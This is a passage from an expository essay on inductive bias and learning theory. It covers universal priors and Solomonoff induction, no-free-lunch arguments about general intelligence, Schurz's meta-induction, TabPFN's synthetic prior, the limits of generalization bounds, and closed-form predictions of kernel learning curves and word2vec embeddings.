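The length of a program depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal computer. A program for one universal computer runs on another if we put a fixed-length translator in front of it, so changing the computer changes the limit on extra loss only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) emphasizes that the computer is the only free parameter in the definition of $M$, and that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of computer.

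Short-run predictions can be strange, though. Suppose we record a 1 for each day the sun rises and a 0 for each day it doesn't, and we design a new universal computer. If a program begins with ten 0s, the computer runs the rest as an ordinary program. Otherwise, it prints a thousand 1s followed by 0s forever. A random program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beginning with ten 0s. After a thousand sunrises, the learner is therefore more than 99.9 percent sure that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

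This is still a universal prior. Every ordinary program is ten bits longer than before, so the learner's total loss is at most ten bits higher than with the original computer. When the sun does rise on day 1,001, the misleading programs drop out and the learner goes back to ordinary predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more general result from *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* by Leike and Hutter (2015). For sequences of any fixed length, a universal prior can have any distribution. Every real dataset is finite, so some universal prior will support practically any prediction somebody might want to make from it. The constant is harmless only when it is small compared with the amount of data, and people usually need a prior when data are scarce.

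Sterkenburg is more critical. He thinks the guarantee comes from including every predictor with some weight, and that it's not clear what the preference for short programs adds. He points out that any prior favors simplicity in some language, since we can always choose a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable. We can also define the same class of universal priors as mixtures with any computable positive weights, without mentioning program length.

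Sterkenburg also objects to treating Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical learners to approximate. For any computable method, however bad, one can design a universal computer and a time limit that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate it therefore amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Recommending a particular approximation would mean arguing for a particular inductive bias, and he thinks people should make that argument directly by asking which data suit the bias. He applies this to Mingard and colleagues' work on the prior of neural networks, where he regards the match with one compression method as a starting point for an explanation.

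### Length relative to what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) accept that there is no absolute notion of simplicity, and respond by measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

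Formally, the computer gets a second input $q$ that contains the held information, such as a snapshot of the web and of the learner's own disks. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces output beginning with $x$. If $q$ contains an interpreter for a better programming language, a program written in that language needs only a short pointer to the interpreter added to it.

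Now let a rival predictor $\mu_p$ have the code $p$. Ebtekar and colleagues measure how much this code helps to predict the data $x$, beyond what $q$ already supplies, by

$$I^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$. Their Theorem 3 implies that

$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le I^q(p:x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference computer. In words, a rival can beat the universal prior substantially only if its code contains information about the data that the learner doesn't have. The proof is short. A universal prior with access to $p$ can look up the rival's code and copy its predictions, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Giving it $q$ as well costs at most another constant. The remaining difference between this better-informed prior and $M^q$ is $I^q(p:x)$.

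Suppose $x$ records the results of 1,000 unpredictable, evenly matched games. A rival whose code happens to contain the results loses nothing, while $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this because the rival's code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the games. If the rival's code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the games, the older limit based on program length grows by millions of bits, but the new limit stays small because the digits don't help predict the results.

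Could somebody write a program that produces a well-informed rival? Another theorem in the paper limits this. Let a program $r$ of $|r|$ bits, with access to $q$ and to coin flips, generate the rival's code $p$. Then

$$\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[2^{I^q(p:x)}\big] \le |r| + c.$$

So a short program can create information about the data only by luck. The chance that the generated code contains at least $s$ bits more than $|r| + c$ is at most $2^{-s}$, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. If all physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues are inclined to assume, the same limit applies to an engineer who designs the rival, since her knowledge is part of what she starts from.

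Neither theorem limits how much the learner can compute, so anything that follows from $q$ by calculation, however long, counts as information the learner already has. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

How a learner uses its past data also matters. After a long run of 0s, the universal prior becomes nearly certain that the next bit of the same sequence is 0. But if a new sequence is starting and the 0s are only available in $q$, the prior still gives 1 at least a fixed probability, because a simple program for the new sequence may well start with 1.

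### What the reply achieves

Together the two theorems show that no predictor accessible to the learner will do much better than $M^q$, but not that $M^q$ will predict well. With the 1,000 games, every accessible predictor does badly, and $M^q$ does about as badly as the rest. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we cannot be sure the world has any particular structure. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore still hold, and the paper addresses the separate question of which method limits regret the most.

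The result also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by stating probabilities near 1/2. Right-or-wrong loss doesn't allow hedging. If a sequence is built to contradict every guess from $M^q$, then $M^q$ is always wrong, but either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time. Neither constant guess needs any information about the data, so no version of the theorem holds for this loss. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural and leave a general limit to future work.

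I think the reply improves on absolute simplicity, because which programs and data a learner has access to is a matter of fact. But someone still has to choose a reference computer. The computer from the sunrise example would use $q$ for only one in 1,024 random programs, and the constant $c$ would absorb the resulting loss. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on a reference computer that keeps these constants small. That is reasonable, but it adds another assumption that doesn't come from the data. And since $M^q$ is no more computable than $M$, a practical learner still needs a way to choose among approximations, which was Sterkenburg's complaint.

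### Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

If no method can learn everything, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), often defined as a system that can do whatever people can do, may seem impossible or at least misnamed. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in public about a related claim, that human intelligence isn't general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the exchange from his side. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. By the paper's account, Hassabis held that brains are general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

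Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory and time, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They then use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, because no single method is best for every problem and a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

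They are right about the most ambitious definitions. Putnam's argument shows this more directly than the averaging theorem does, because it constructs, for each computable predictor, a computable sequence that the predictor never learns to predict. It also counts against the claim attributed to Hassabis, if brains are computable and "learn" means predicting a pattern from its earlier part. A person with enough paper could carry out any program they were given, but they would be following instructions rather than learning. Similarly, a Turing machine is general in what it can compute, not in what it can learn, and the eight-unit network that can express all 256 three-bit rules still needs a bias to choose among them.

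But the fraction of functions a system can represent is a poor measure of how general it is in practice, because nearly all possible functions are patternless and nobody wants to learn them.

Under the theorems, specialists have no advantage over generalists either when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The argument about energy is separate, because the averaging theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have common structure, though it can hurt when they compete for a network's capacity.

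If a mixture gives 1,000 specialist predictors equal weights, the mixture limit guarantees that its total loss on any sequence, however long, exceeds the best specialist's by at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Breadth therefore requires almost no extra data, but it can require much more computation, because a straightforward mixture runs all 1,000 specialists. Some large networks reduce this computation by sending each query to only part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count such designs as evidence for specialization, but one could equally call the whole system a generalist. Their slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't fold our laundry is therefore a claim about engineering efficiency, which the theorems don't settle.

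Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no meaning until somebody specifies the tasks. He scores a system $A$ by

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big],$$

its average performance $\Pi$ on tasks $\tau$ from a distribution $\mu$, within a resource budget $B$. This has the same form as Wolpert's inner product, with one list for the system and one for the world, and I think it's the right way to read both sides of the dispute.

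Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy a system's generality. That can be true if generality is a yes/no property defined by a sharp threshold, but the system's average score changes more gradually. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one percent of the probability moves to tasks on which the system fails completely, its average falls by at most 0.01.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This target is at least as broad as many of the definitions they reject, and they mainly object to calling it general. No theorem here rules it out, since useful tasks are a tiny subset of all possible tasks. Whether a single system can reach it depends on how much structure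 the useful tasks share and how much computation it takes to exploit that structure.

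## Can past experience justify a prior?

Someone who needs an inductive bias might keep the ones that have worked. Engineers reuse methods that did well on earlier problems, and their sense of what to try comes from years of experience. Ebtekar and colleagues trace the source of these biases further back, to the billions of years of evolution that shaped the engineers' brains.

In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg calls it naive to argue that past success justifies induction, because Hume had already shown that this is circular. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that one can defend the opposite policy, expecting past patterns to reverse, in the same way. That policy has failed so far, so someone who follows it should expect it to start succeeding.

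### Past problems as training data

Ebtekar and colleagues state the objection as a counting theorem. Suppose a learner has already faced ten three-bit problems, found out the complete rule each time, and seen that all ten rules were parity. The eleventh problem can still have any of the 256 rules. If a twelfth problem will follow, there are $256^2 = 65{,}536$ possible ordered pairs of rules for the two problems, and each rule comes eleventh in 256 of them.

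Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen the first $m$. Then $k^{(N-m)n}$ continuations remain, and any given function comes next in $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them. To prove this, we number every possible function. The list of problems is then a function from each problem's position to the number of its function, and the past problems are its training data, so the counting argument for ordinary learning applies unchanged.

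Equal counts mean equal probabilities only under a uniform prior over sequences of problems, and a slight departure from it is enough for learning. Suppose a learner assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that all problems have the same rule, and otherwise treats the rules as independent and uniformly random. After four problems with the same rule, it will be about 94 percent sure of the hypothesis.

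But under a rival hypothesis, the rule stays the same for four problems and then reverses every answer from the fifth on. If the learner also gave this hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance at the start, the two hypotheses are still equally probable after four problems, because data can't change the relative probability of hypotheses that agree on everything seen so far. The learner needs a preference for constancy before the first problem. If that preference came from wider experience, the same argument applies to that experience.

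### Selection in a toy population

Ebtekar and colleagues use an imaginary population to test whether evolution could stop this regress, since our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little and their descendants learn well. Each creature's genes fix one function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Every day the environment presents a number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, and on the fourth day a new number appears, say 0.

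Selection changes a population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior. If all functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 survives the first three days. Among these survivors, every possible output for 0 is equally common, so only one in 19 survives the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. The survivors would survive again if 4, 8 or 11 came back, but selection has not improved their chances on 0.

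Now suppose we add some creatures that compute $f(x) = x$ to the uniform population. The table shows the survival rate on the fourth and seventh days if each day's number is new.

| Extra creatures computing $f(x)=x$ | Survival on day 4 | Survival on day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One in a million | 5.9% | 98.0% |
| One in a thousand | 88% | over 99.9% |

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a population that starts with no bias can never learn one. They add that real evolution didn't start from a uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute would have been more common than others.

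This explains how a bias could exist before any learning, but not why it helped. For the bias to help, simple circuits also had to be able to pass the environment's tests. If survival had instead required the cubic $f_2$ from the earlier arithmetic example, which also maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves but maps 0 to 9, the extra creatures would have survived for three days and died on the fourth. With one extra creature in a thousand, the survival rate on the fourth day would have been 0.7 percent, much worse than with no bias.

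### Following the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends the weaker claim that a learner can use track records to predict nearly as well as the best method available. Hans Reichenbach had earlier defended ordinary induction as the best we can do, but he couldn't rule out that a clairvoyant would do better. Schurz's *meta-induction* avoids this problem by applying induction to methods. The learner bases predictions on the methods that have predicted best so far, and so would follow a clairvoyant who had the best record. The learner considers only *accessible* methods, those whose predictions and records the learner can see.

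Copying the current leader doesn't always work. Suppose the candidates are "always 0" and "always 1", ties go to "always 0", and the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The leader is then wrong every time, although each candidate is right half the time. Schurz therefore uses a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, in which a method's weight grows exponentially with its total score. If each prediction scores between 0 and 1, the average scores after $n$ rounds with $m$ methods satisfy

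$$s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{meta}} \le 1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten methods, meta-induction is at most 8.5 percentage points behind the best of them after 1,000 rounds, and at most 0.85 points behind after 100,000. The guarantee holds for every sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires a scoring rule, such as squared error, under which the loss from the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses.

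Schurz then uses this result to defend ordinary induction. Inductive methods have had the best track record so far, so anyone who relies on track records should keep using them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the theorem supports relying on track records without assuming anything about the future.

Wolpert accepts the theorem but denies that it solves Hume's problem. Every way of combining the candidates' predictions is still wrong about the next bit half the time when averaged over all target functions. This is compatible with Schurz's guarantee, which compares methods one world at a time. Meta-induction might beat a rival by 50 points in ten out of 1,000 worlds and lose by about half a point in the other 990, so that the two tie on average. Wolpert says conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because of such a pattern. Schurz replies that his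 guarantee needs no prior, whereas the tie depends on a uniform one.

Wolpert also objects to the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. In his example, one candidate always predicts the most common answer in the training data and another always predicts the least common. The two always disagree, so cross-validation chooses one and anti-cross-validation the other. If every answer in the data is yes and every unseen answer is no, cross-validation gets all the unseen answers wrong and anti-cross-validation gets them all right. But the learner in this example makes all its predictions from a fixed training set, whereas Schurz's learner finds out after each round whether it was right and would soon change its weights. The example limits where Schurz's guarantee applies but doesn't refute it. Wolpert makes a similar point about science, where researchers compare only a few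 theories and don't revise them after every observation.

Even with feedback after every round, the guarantee doesn't show that a good record will continue. Suppose method A is always right for 1,000 rounds while method B is always wrong, and then they switch. Meta-induction keeps relying on A for nearly all of the next 1,000 rounds, so it is wrong nearly every time. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because over the full 2,000 rounds A, B and meta-induction are each right about half the time. A learner that discarded the record after round 1,000 and restarted with equal weights would finish the second 1,000 rounds at most 4.7 percentage points behind B. The theorem supports a policy for a whole run of predictions, but it gives no reason to believe that the current leader's bias fits what comes next.

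### Local facts and chosen models

Hume looked for one principle behind all inductions, the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss several philosophers who think this was a mistake. Elliott Sober argues that every induction needs some assumption, but this doesn't mean they all need the same one, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother.

According to John Norton's *material theory of induction*, set out in his 2021 book, facts about a domain, rather than universal rules, justify the inductions people make there. On this view, the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network suit photographs because a frog is still a frog wherever it appears in the picture. No similar fact supports using the same network for a table whose columns could be in any order. This fits the evidence that different datasets need different biases.

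But people learned those facts by induction too, and each earlier induction needed its own facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds it less troubling than Hume's circle, in which all inductive reasoning depends on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Smaller assumptions are easier to work with. For example, somebody can shift a few thousand photographs and check whether people still give them the same labels, although applying the result to other photographs is again an induction. Marc Lange objects instead that scientists have sometimes made inductions in fields where they had hardly any theory to draw on.

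Norton rejects all formal schemes for induction, including the Bayesian one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep formal rules but point out that many of them, like cross-validation, take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which contains the user's assumptions. For *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the function with the fewest training errors, it is the model class $F$. With $N$ independent examples, the expected true risk of the chosen function exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

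$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2N}},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of functions in the class. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. Picking the function with the most training errors would instead lead to within 2.6 points of the worst in the class. A Bayesian learner's second input is its prior. If the prior expresses what the user really believes, the user must also expect the learner's predictions to be the best available.

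Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that such methods are justified relative to a model, and this seems right. It answers Wolpert's claim that a standard method is no better justified than its opposite. They acknowledge that it doesn't justify the model itself. Justifying the choice of model requires appealing to earlier inferences, which have assumptions of their own, and this soon leads to the general problem of induction. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. Users don't specify a neural network's assumptions as an input, so it isn't clear what the justification would be relative to.

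### A prior that fits without a proof

The regress concerns the reasons people can give for a prior, which is a separate question from whether the prior fits the world. Wolpert's formula for a learner's error doesn't depend on whether anyone can defend the learner's bias. The creatures that computed $f(x) = x$ survived even though they had no reason to expect to.

People can also write down a prior based on what they already believe and test it, without first settling the problem of induction. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) did this for tabular data in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained their neural network, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones.

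A program generates each artificial table from a randomly drawn *causal model*, a diagram of quantities with arrows from causes to effects. It feeds random numbers into the quantities that have no causes and passes the results along the arrows. At each arrow it transforms the values, for example with a small random neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. It then picks some of the quantities as input columns and another as the column to predict. Each new set of random numbers produces another row. The program also distorts or rounds some values and leaves others out, because real tables have similar complications.

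During training, the team hid part of the target column, and the network learned to fill it in from the rest of the table. Its weights then stay fixed. A user supplies a new table with some answers missing, and TabPFN predicts them in a single pass. The predictions approximate those of a Bayesian whose prior is the program's distribution over tables.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. The task was to predict a class in 29 of them and a number in 28. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. The table gives the average scores for TabPFN and its strongest single rival, CatBoost, which is based on decision trees. Tuning means searching for better settings for up to four hours per dataset.

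| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a class, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a class, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict classes and still did better than the tuned rivals. With half the training rows, it did as well as the next best method with all of them. CatBoost won on some datasets, and the scaled scores don't show the absolute size of the differences. *TabPFN-2.5*, a later version from the same developers, Prior Labs, was also trained on artificial tables and accepts up to 50,000 rows. Macinchem's *TabPFN 3 technical report* (2026) repeats the claim that the next version outperforms all other models on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables.

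Because TabPFN's training included no real tables, its fit to them must come largely from its design. Hollmann and colleagues set up the program that generated its training tables to cover features they expected in real ones, such as irrelevant columns, missing values and sudden jumps. They also designed the network so that the order of rows and columns doesn't matter. These choices draw on what people had already learned from real tables. A team could use more of that experience by trying several versions of such a program on real tables and keeping the best.

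TabPFN's training on 100 million artificial tables can't be the whole explanation either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, a network trained on the output of random programs must also have had a suitable bias before training. The same reasoning applies to TabPFN.

TabPFN's success shows that a neural network with a suitable bias can beat decision trees on tables, something ordinary networks generally don't do. TabPFN could succeed even if real tables don't come from causal models like those used to generate its artificial ones, because its prior only had to give enough weight to relationships that resemble those in real tables.

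The 57 datasets are now past problems too, and anyone with a new table has to assume that it resembles them. Hollmann and colleagues think this assumption is likely to fail for larger tables and for predicting numbers that change very abruptly, where they expect CatBoost and similar methods to do better.

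## Can the result of training be predicted from measured data statistics?

Hollmann and colleagues found out how well TabPFN's prior fits real tables by running it on 57 of them. It would be cheaper to measure a few properties of a dataset and calculate how well a learner will do. Learning theorists have often tried for something more ambitious, a formula that works without any information about the data distribution. Such a formula usually takes the form of a *generalization bound*,

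$$\text{true risk} < \text{training error} + C(h, S),$$

where $S$ is the training data, $h$ is the function the learner returned, and $C$ is some measure of complexity, such as the size of the network's weights. A bound is *tight* if the two sides are close.

In practice these measures have a mixed record. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 of them on over 10,000 trained convolutional networks and reported some promising measures and some surprising failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures more strictly and found, for each one, at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization.

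*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a better formula of this kind can't solve the problem. Suppose a model class can produce every yes/no labeling of some set of $d$ inputs (the largest such $d$ is its *VC dimension*), and the learner has at most $d/2$ examples. Then no estimate based only on the training data, the returned function and the model class is reliably within about 1/8 of the true risk for all learners and all data distributions.

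The three-bit table shows why. Suppose a learner has returned parity, and all eight inputs are equally likely. In the first case, the learner always returns parity whenever it fits the data, and parity is the target function, so the true risk is 0. In the second, the learner picked at random among the eight rules that fit, and any of the eight may be the target function, so the true risk averages 3/16. The training data and the returned rule are the same in both cases, so the estimate must be the same. The best compromise is 3/32, which is 3/32 too high in the first case and, on average, 3/32 too low in the second. With $n$ examples and $d$ possible inputs, the best compromise is $(d-n)/4d$, which is 1/8 when $n$ is half of $d$. The theorem is about large $d$, where the true risk in the second case is nearly always close to its average.

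The inputs in this argument can be ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a collection of natural images, with half as many training examples as images and no assumption about how the images relate to their labels.

The argument depends on not knowing the learner. If we know that a learner ignores its data and always returns the same rule, its training error is a good estimate of its true risk. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider estimates that use a complete description of the learner. They find that a learner that does well on a suitable part of a rich model class can't have a tight bound for every distribution.

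The example uses parity rules over different subsets of the input bits. Any two such rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner favors some of these rules and returns a favored one whenever it fits the data. Its true risk is 0 if the target function is the returned rule, and 1/2 if the target is a different parity rule that fits the same data. Any estimate of the risk is therefore off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. In a version with 11 possible outputs, the true risk is either 0 or 10/11, and the probability of estimating it to within about 0.45 is at most 0.6, compared with 0.5 for flipping a coin between the two values.

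These theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for a specified set of distributions, and they don't apply to tests on held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues think such tests explain little, because they only measure the result after training. They also acknowledge that their results are open to other interpretations. Someone interested in one trained network can check whether a bound is tight for it, and may not care that the bound fails elsewhere. But a forecast of the true risk has to use some information about how inputs relate to outputs in the world.

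### Guarantees computed after training

The limit based on program length gets some of this information from the learned function, because a short function fits the data only if the data have a simple pattern. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applied such a limit to language models, treating each document as one example. Because the loss on a document can exceed 1, the limit on the generalization gap must be multiplied by the range of possible losses.

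Log loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing each prediction with a small share $\alpha$ of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits. They also had to shorten the description of the model, so they trained far fewer numbers than the model has weights and used a fixed formula to calculate the changes to the random initial weights from them.

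The resulting guarantees were better than random guessing for models with more than 800 million weights, and larger models had better guarantees. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the approach by treating tokens, not whole documents, as the data points, which gives many more data points for the same dataset.

These guarantees are informative, but they can't be used to forecast the result of training because they depend on the trained model's training loss and compressed size, which nobody knows beforehand. They also apply to the specially trained compressible model, not to an ordinary one trained on the same text. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether explanations of this general kind apply to the networks people use in practice.

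### Learning curves from the covariance of images

The formula for kernel regression can forecast the error before training, using only the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and the amount of the target in each eigenfunction, $v_i^2$. Finding the eigenfunctions normally means calculating the similarity of every pair of examples in a large sample and then analyzing the resulting matrix. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortcut for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them.

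They first measure the *covariance matrix* of the images, which contains the average product of each pair of pixel values after subtracting the mean image. This matrix gives *principal directions*, which are weighted combinations of pixels that are uncorrelated with one another. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the images along direction $i$, and let $z_i$ be an image's position along that direction, divided by $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$.

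The next step is an educated guess about the eigenfunctions. Karkada and colleagues propose that they are close to *Hermite polynomials* in these coordinates, such as $z_1$, $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $z_1z_2$. If the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, these polynomials are mutually orthogonal. The proposed eigenvalue of a polynomial whose degree in direction $i$ is $\alpha_i$ is

$$\lambda = c_\ell\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots,$$

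where $\ell$ is the total degree and the numbers $c_\ell$ come from the kernel's formula and the typical length of an input.

For the widely used Gaussian kernel, each additional degree divides $c_\ell$ by the square of the kernel's width. Suppose the squared width is 100 and the variances along three directions are 4, 1 and 0.1. Relative to the eigenvalue of the constant pattern, the eigenvalues are 0.04 for $z_1$, 0.01 for $z_2$, 0.0016 for $z_1^2-1$ and 0.001 for $z_3$. The learner therefore needs fewer examples to learn a curved pattern along the direction with the largest variance than a straight-line pattern along the direction with the smallest.

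In the third step, Karkada and colleagues measure the target's coefficient for each polynomial by averaging the product of the label and the polynomial over a sample of images. Real images aren't exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap somewhat, and a naive calculation would count some parts of the target more than once. They therefore remove from each polynomial its overlap with the earlier ones. Finally, they put the eigenvalues and the coefficients into the error formula, which gives the expected error for any number of training examples.

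They tested the method on ImageNet, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-5m, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10. Some targets were artificial polynomials of the images, and others came from the real labels, reduced to two values. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones, though no part of the calculation was fitted to a learning curve. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the method also correctly predicted how many examples are needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5, as well as how fast that number grows as the target becomes harder.

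The method could predict the result of training from the covariance matrix alone when the target was artificial, because its formula is known. It also needed true labels for a real task, as the random-label experiment would suggest.

Karkada and colleagues prove their guess about the eigenfunctions only for Gaussian data and only in two limiting cases. For real data they treat it as a claim to test. It fails if the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data and, for some kernels, if the data vary in too few directions. The data must also be, in their words, "Gaussian enough". Agreement worsened from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, so the method works better for complicated images than for simple ones.

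The method fails on the earlier example of three pixels, in which the third equals the product of the first two. The covariance matrix is the same as for three independent coin flips, so the method proposes the same eigenfunctions for both. But in the pixel example $z_1z_2$ and $z_3$ are the same function, so they can't be two separate eigenfunctions.

Some of this carries over to neural networks. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on single Hermite polynomials, using both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images. With the step size and initial weights they used, the networks changed their internal features during training, which kernel regression cannot do. The training time to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long. The kernel theory predicts the order in which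 these networks learn simple targets, but it hasn't been shown to predict their error on a real classification task.

### Word vectors from word counts

Researchers can calculate most of what training produces in word2vec (2013), a simple language model that represents each word by a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Training raises the inner product of two embeddings if the words often occur near each other, and lowers it for pairs of words drawn at random. Although word2vec isn't trained on analogies, its embeddings can be used to solve them. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a list of numbers close to the embedding of "queen".

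Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculate the embeddings from word counts. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur in the same short stretch of text. If words were independent, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The quantity that matters is the relative deviation from this, which in the simplest version of the model is

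$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

It is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and $-2$ if they never occur together.

Karkada and colleagues replace the word2vec loss with a simpler one that is nearly the same when the embeddings are small. They weight the word pairs so that, up to constants, this loss is the squared difference between the matrix $M$ and the matrix of inner products of the embeddings. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, the best embeddings come from the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues.

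The calculation also shows how training gets there. If the initial weights are tiny, the embeddings acquire one eigenvector at a time. The component with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ appears at about

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2},$$

where $s_k^2$ is its initial size. With an initial size of one millionth, components with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1 appear at times of about 1.6, 3.1 and 13.8. If training stops early, the embeddings lack the later components.

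The team checked the approximations on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and representing each word with 200 numbers. The table gives accuracy on a standard set of analogies.

| How the embeddings were obtained | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Training word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the simplified loss | 65.1% |
| Calculating directly from $M$ | 66.3% |
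| Calculating from an older matrix, with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Calculating from the older matrix | 8.4% |

The older matrix contains $\ln(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, which would minimize the word2vec loss exactly if each word's embedding had enough numbers. With only 200 numbers per word, the embeddings can only approximate that matrix, and training does not produce the closest approximation in squared error. All three calculations use the same word counts, so the improved prediction came from a better theory of training.

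The result needed no human labels, and Karkada and colleagues did not fit any constants to trained embeddings. But they justified their two main approximations by showing that the results resemble word2vec's. For most other weightings of the word pairs, they don't know which embeddings training will find, and no efficient general method is known for finding the best ones.

Two later papers apply similar reasoning to larger models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives geometric patterns in embeddings from symmetries in word co-occurrence, and finds them in deep transformers as well as in word-embedding models. The patterns survive substantial changes to the co-occurrence counts, which the paper attributes to many words jointly contributing to the patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*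 (2026) uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. On average, words close together in the tree co-occur more often than chance predicts, and the effect fades quickly with distance. The paper uses this average trend to derive how embeddings should arrange such categories, ignoring variation between individual word pairs.

### Scaling exponents from the statistics of text

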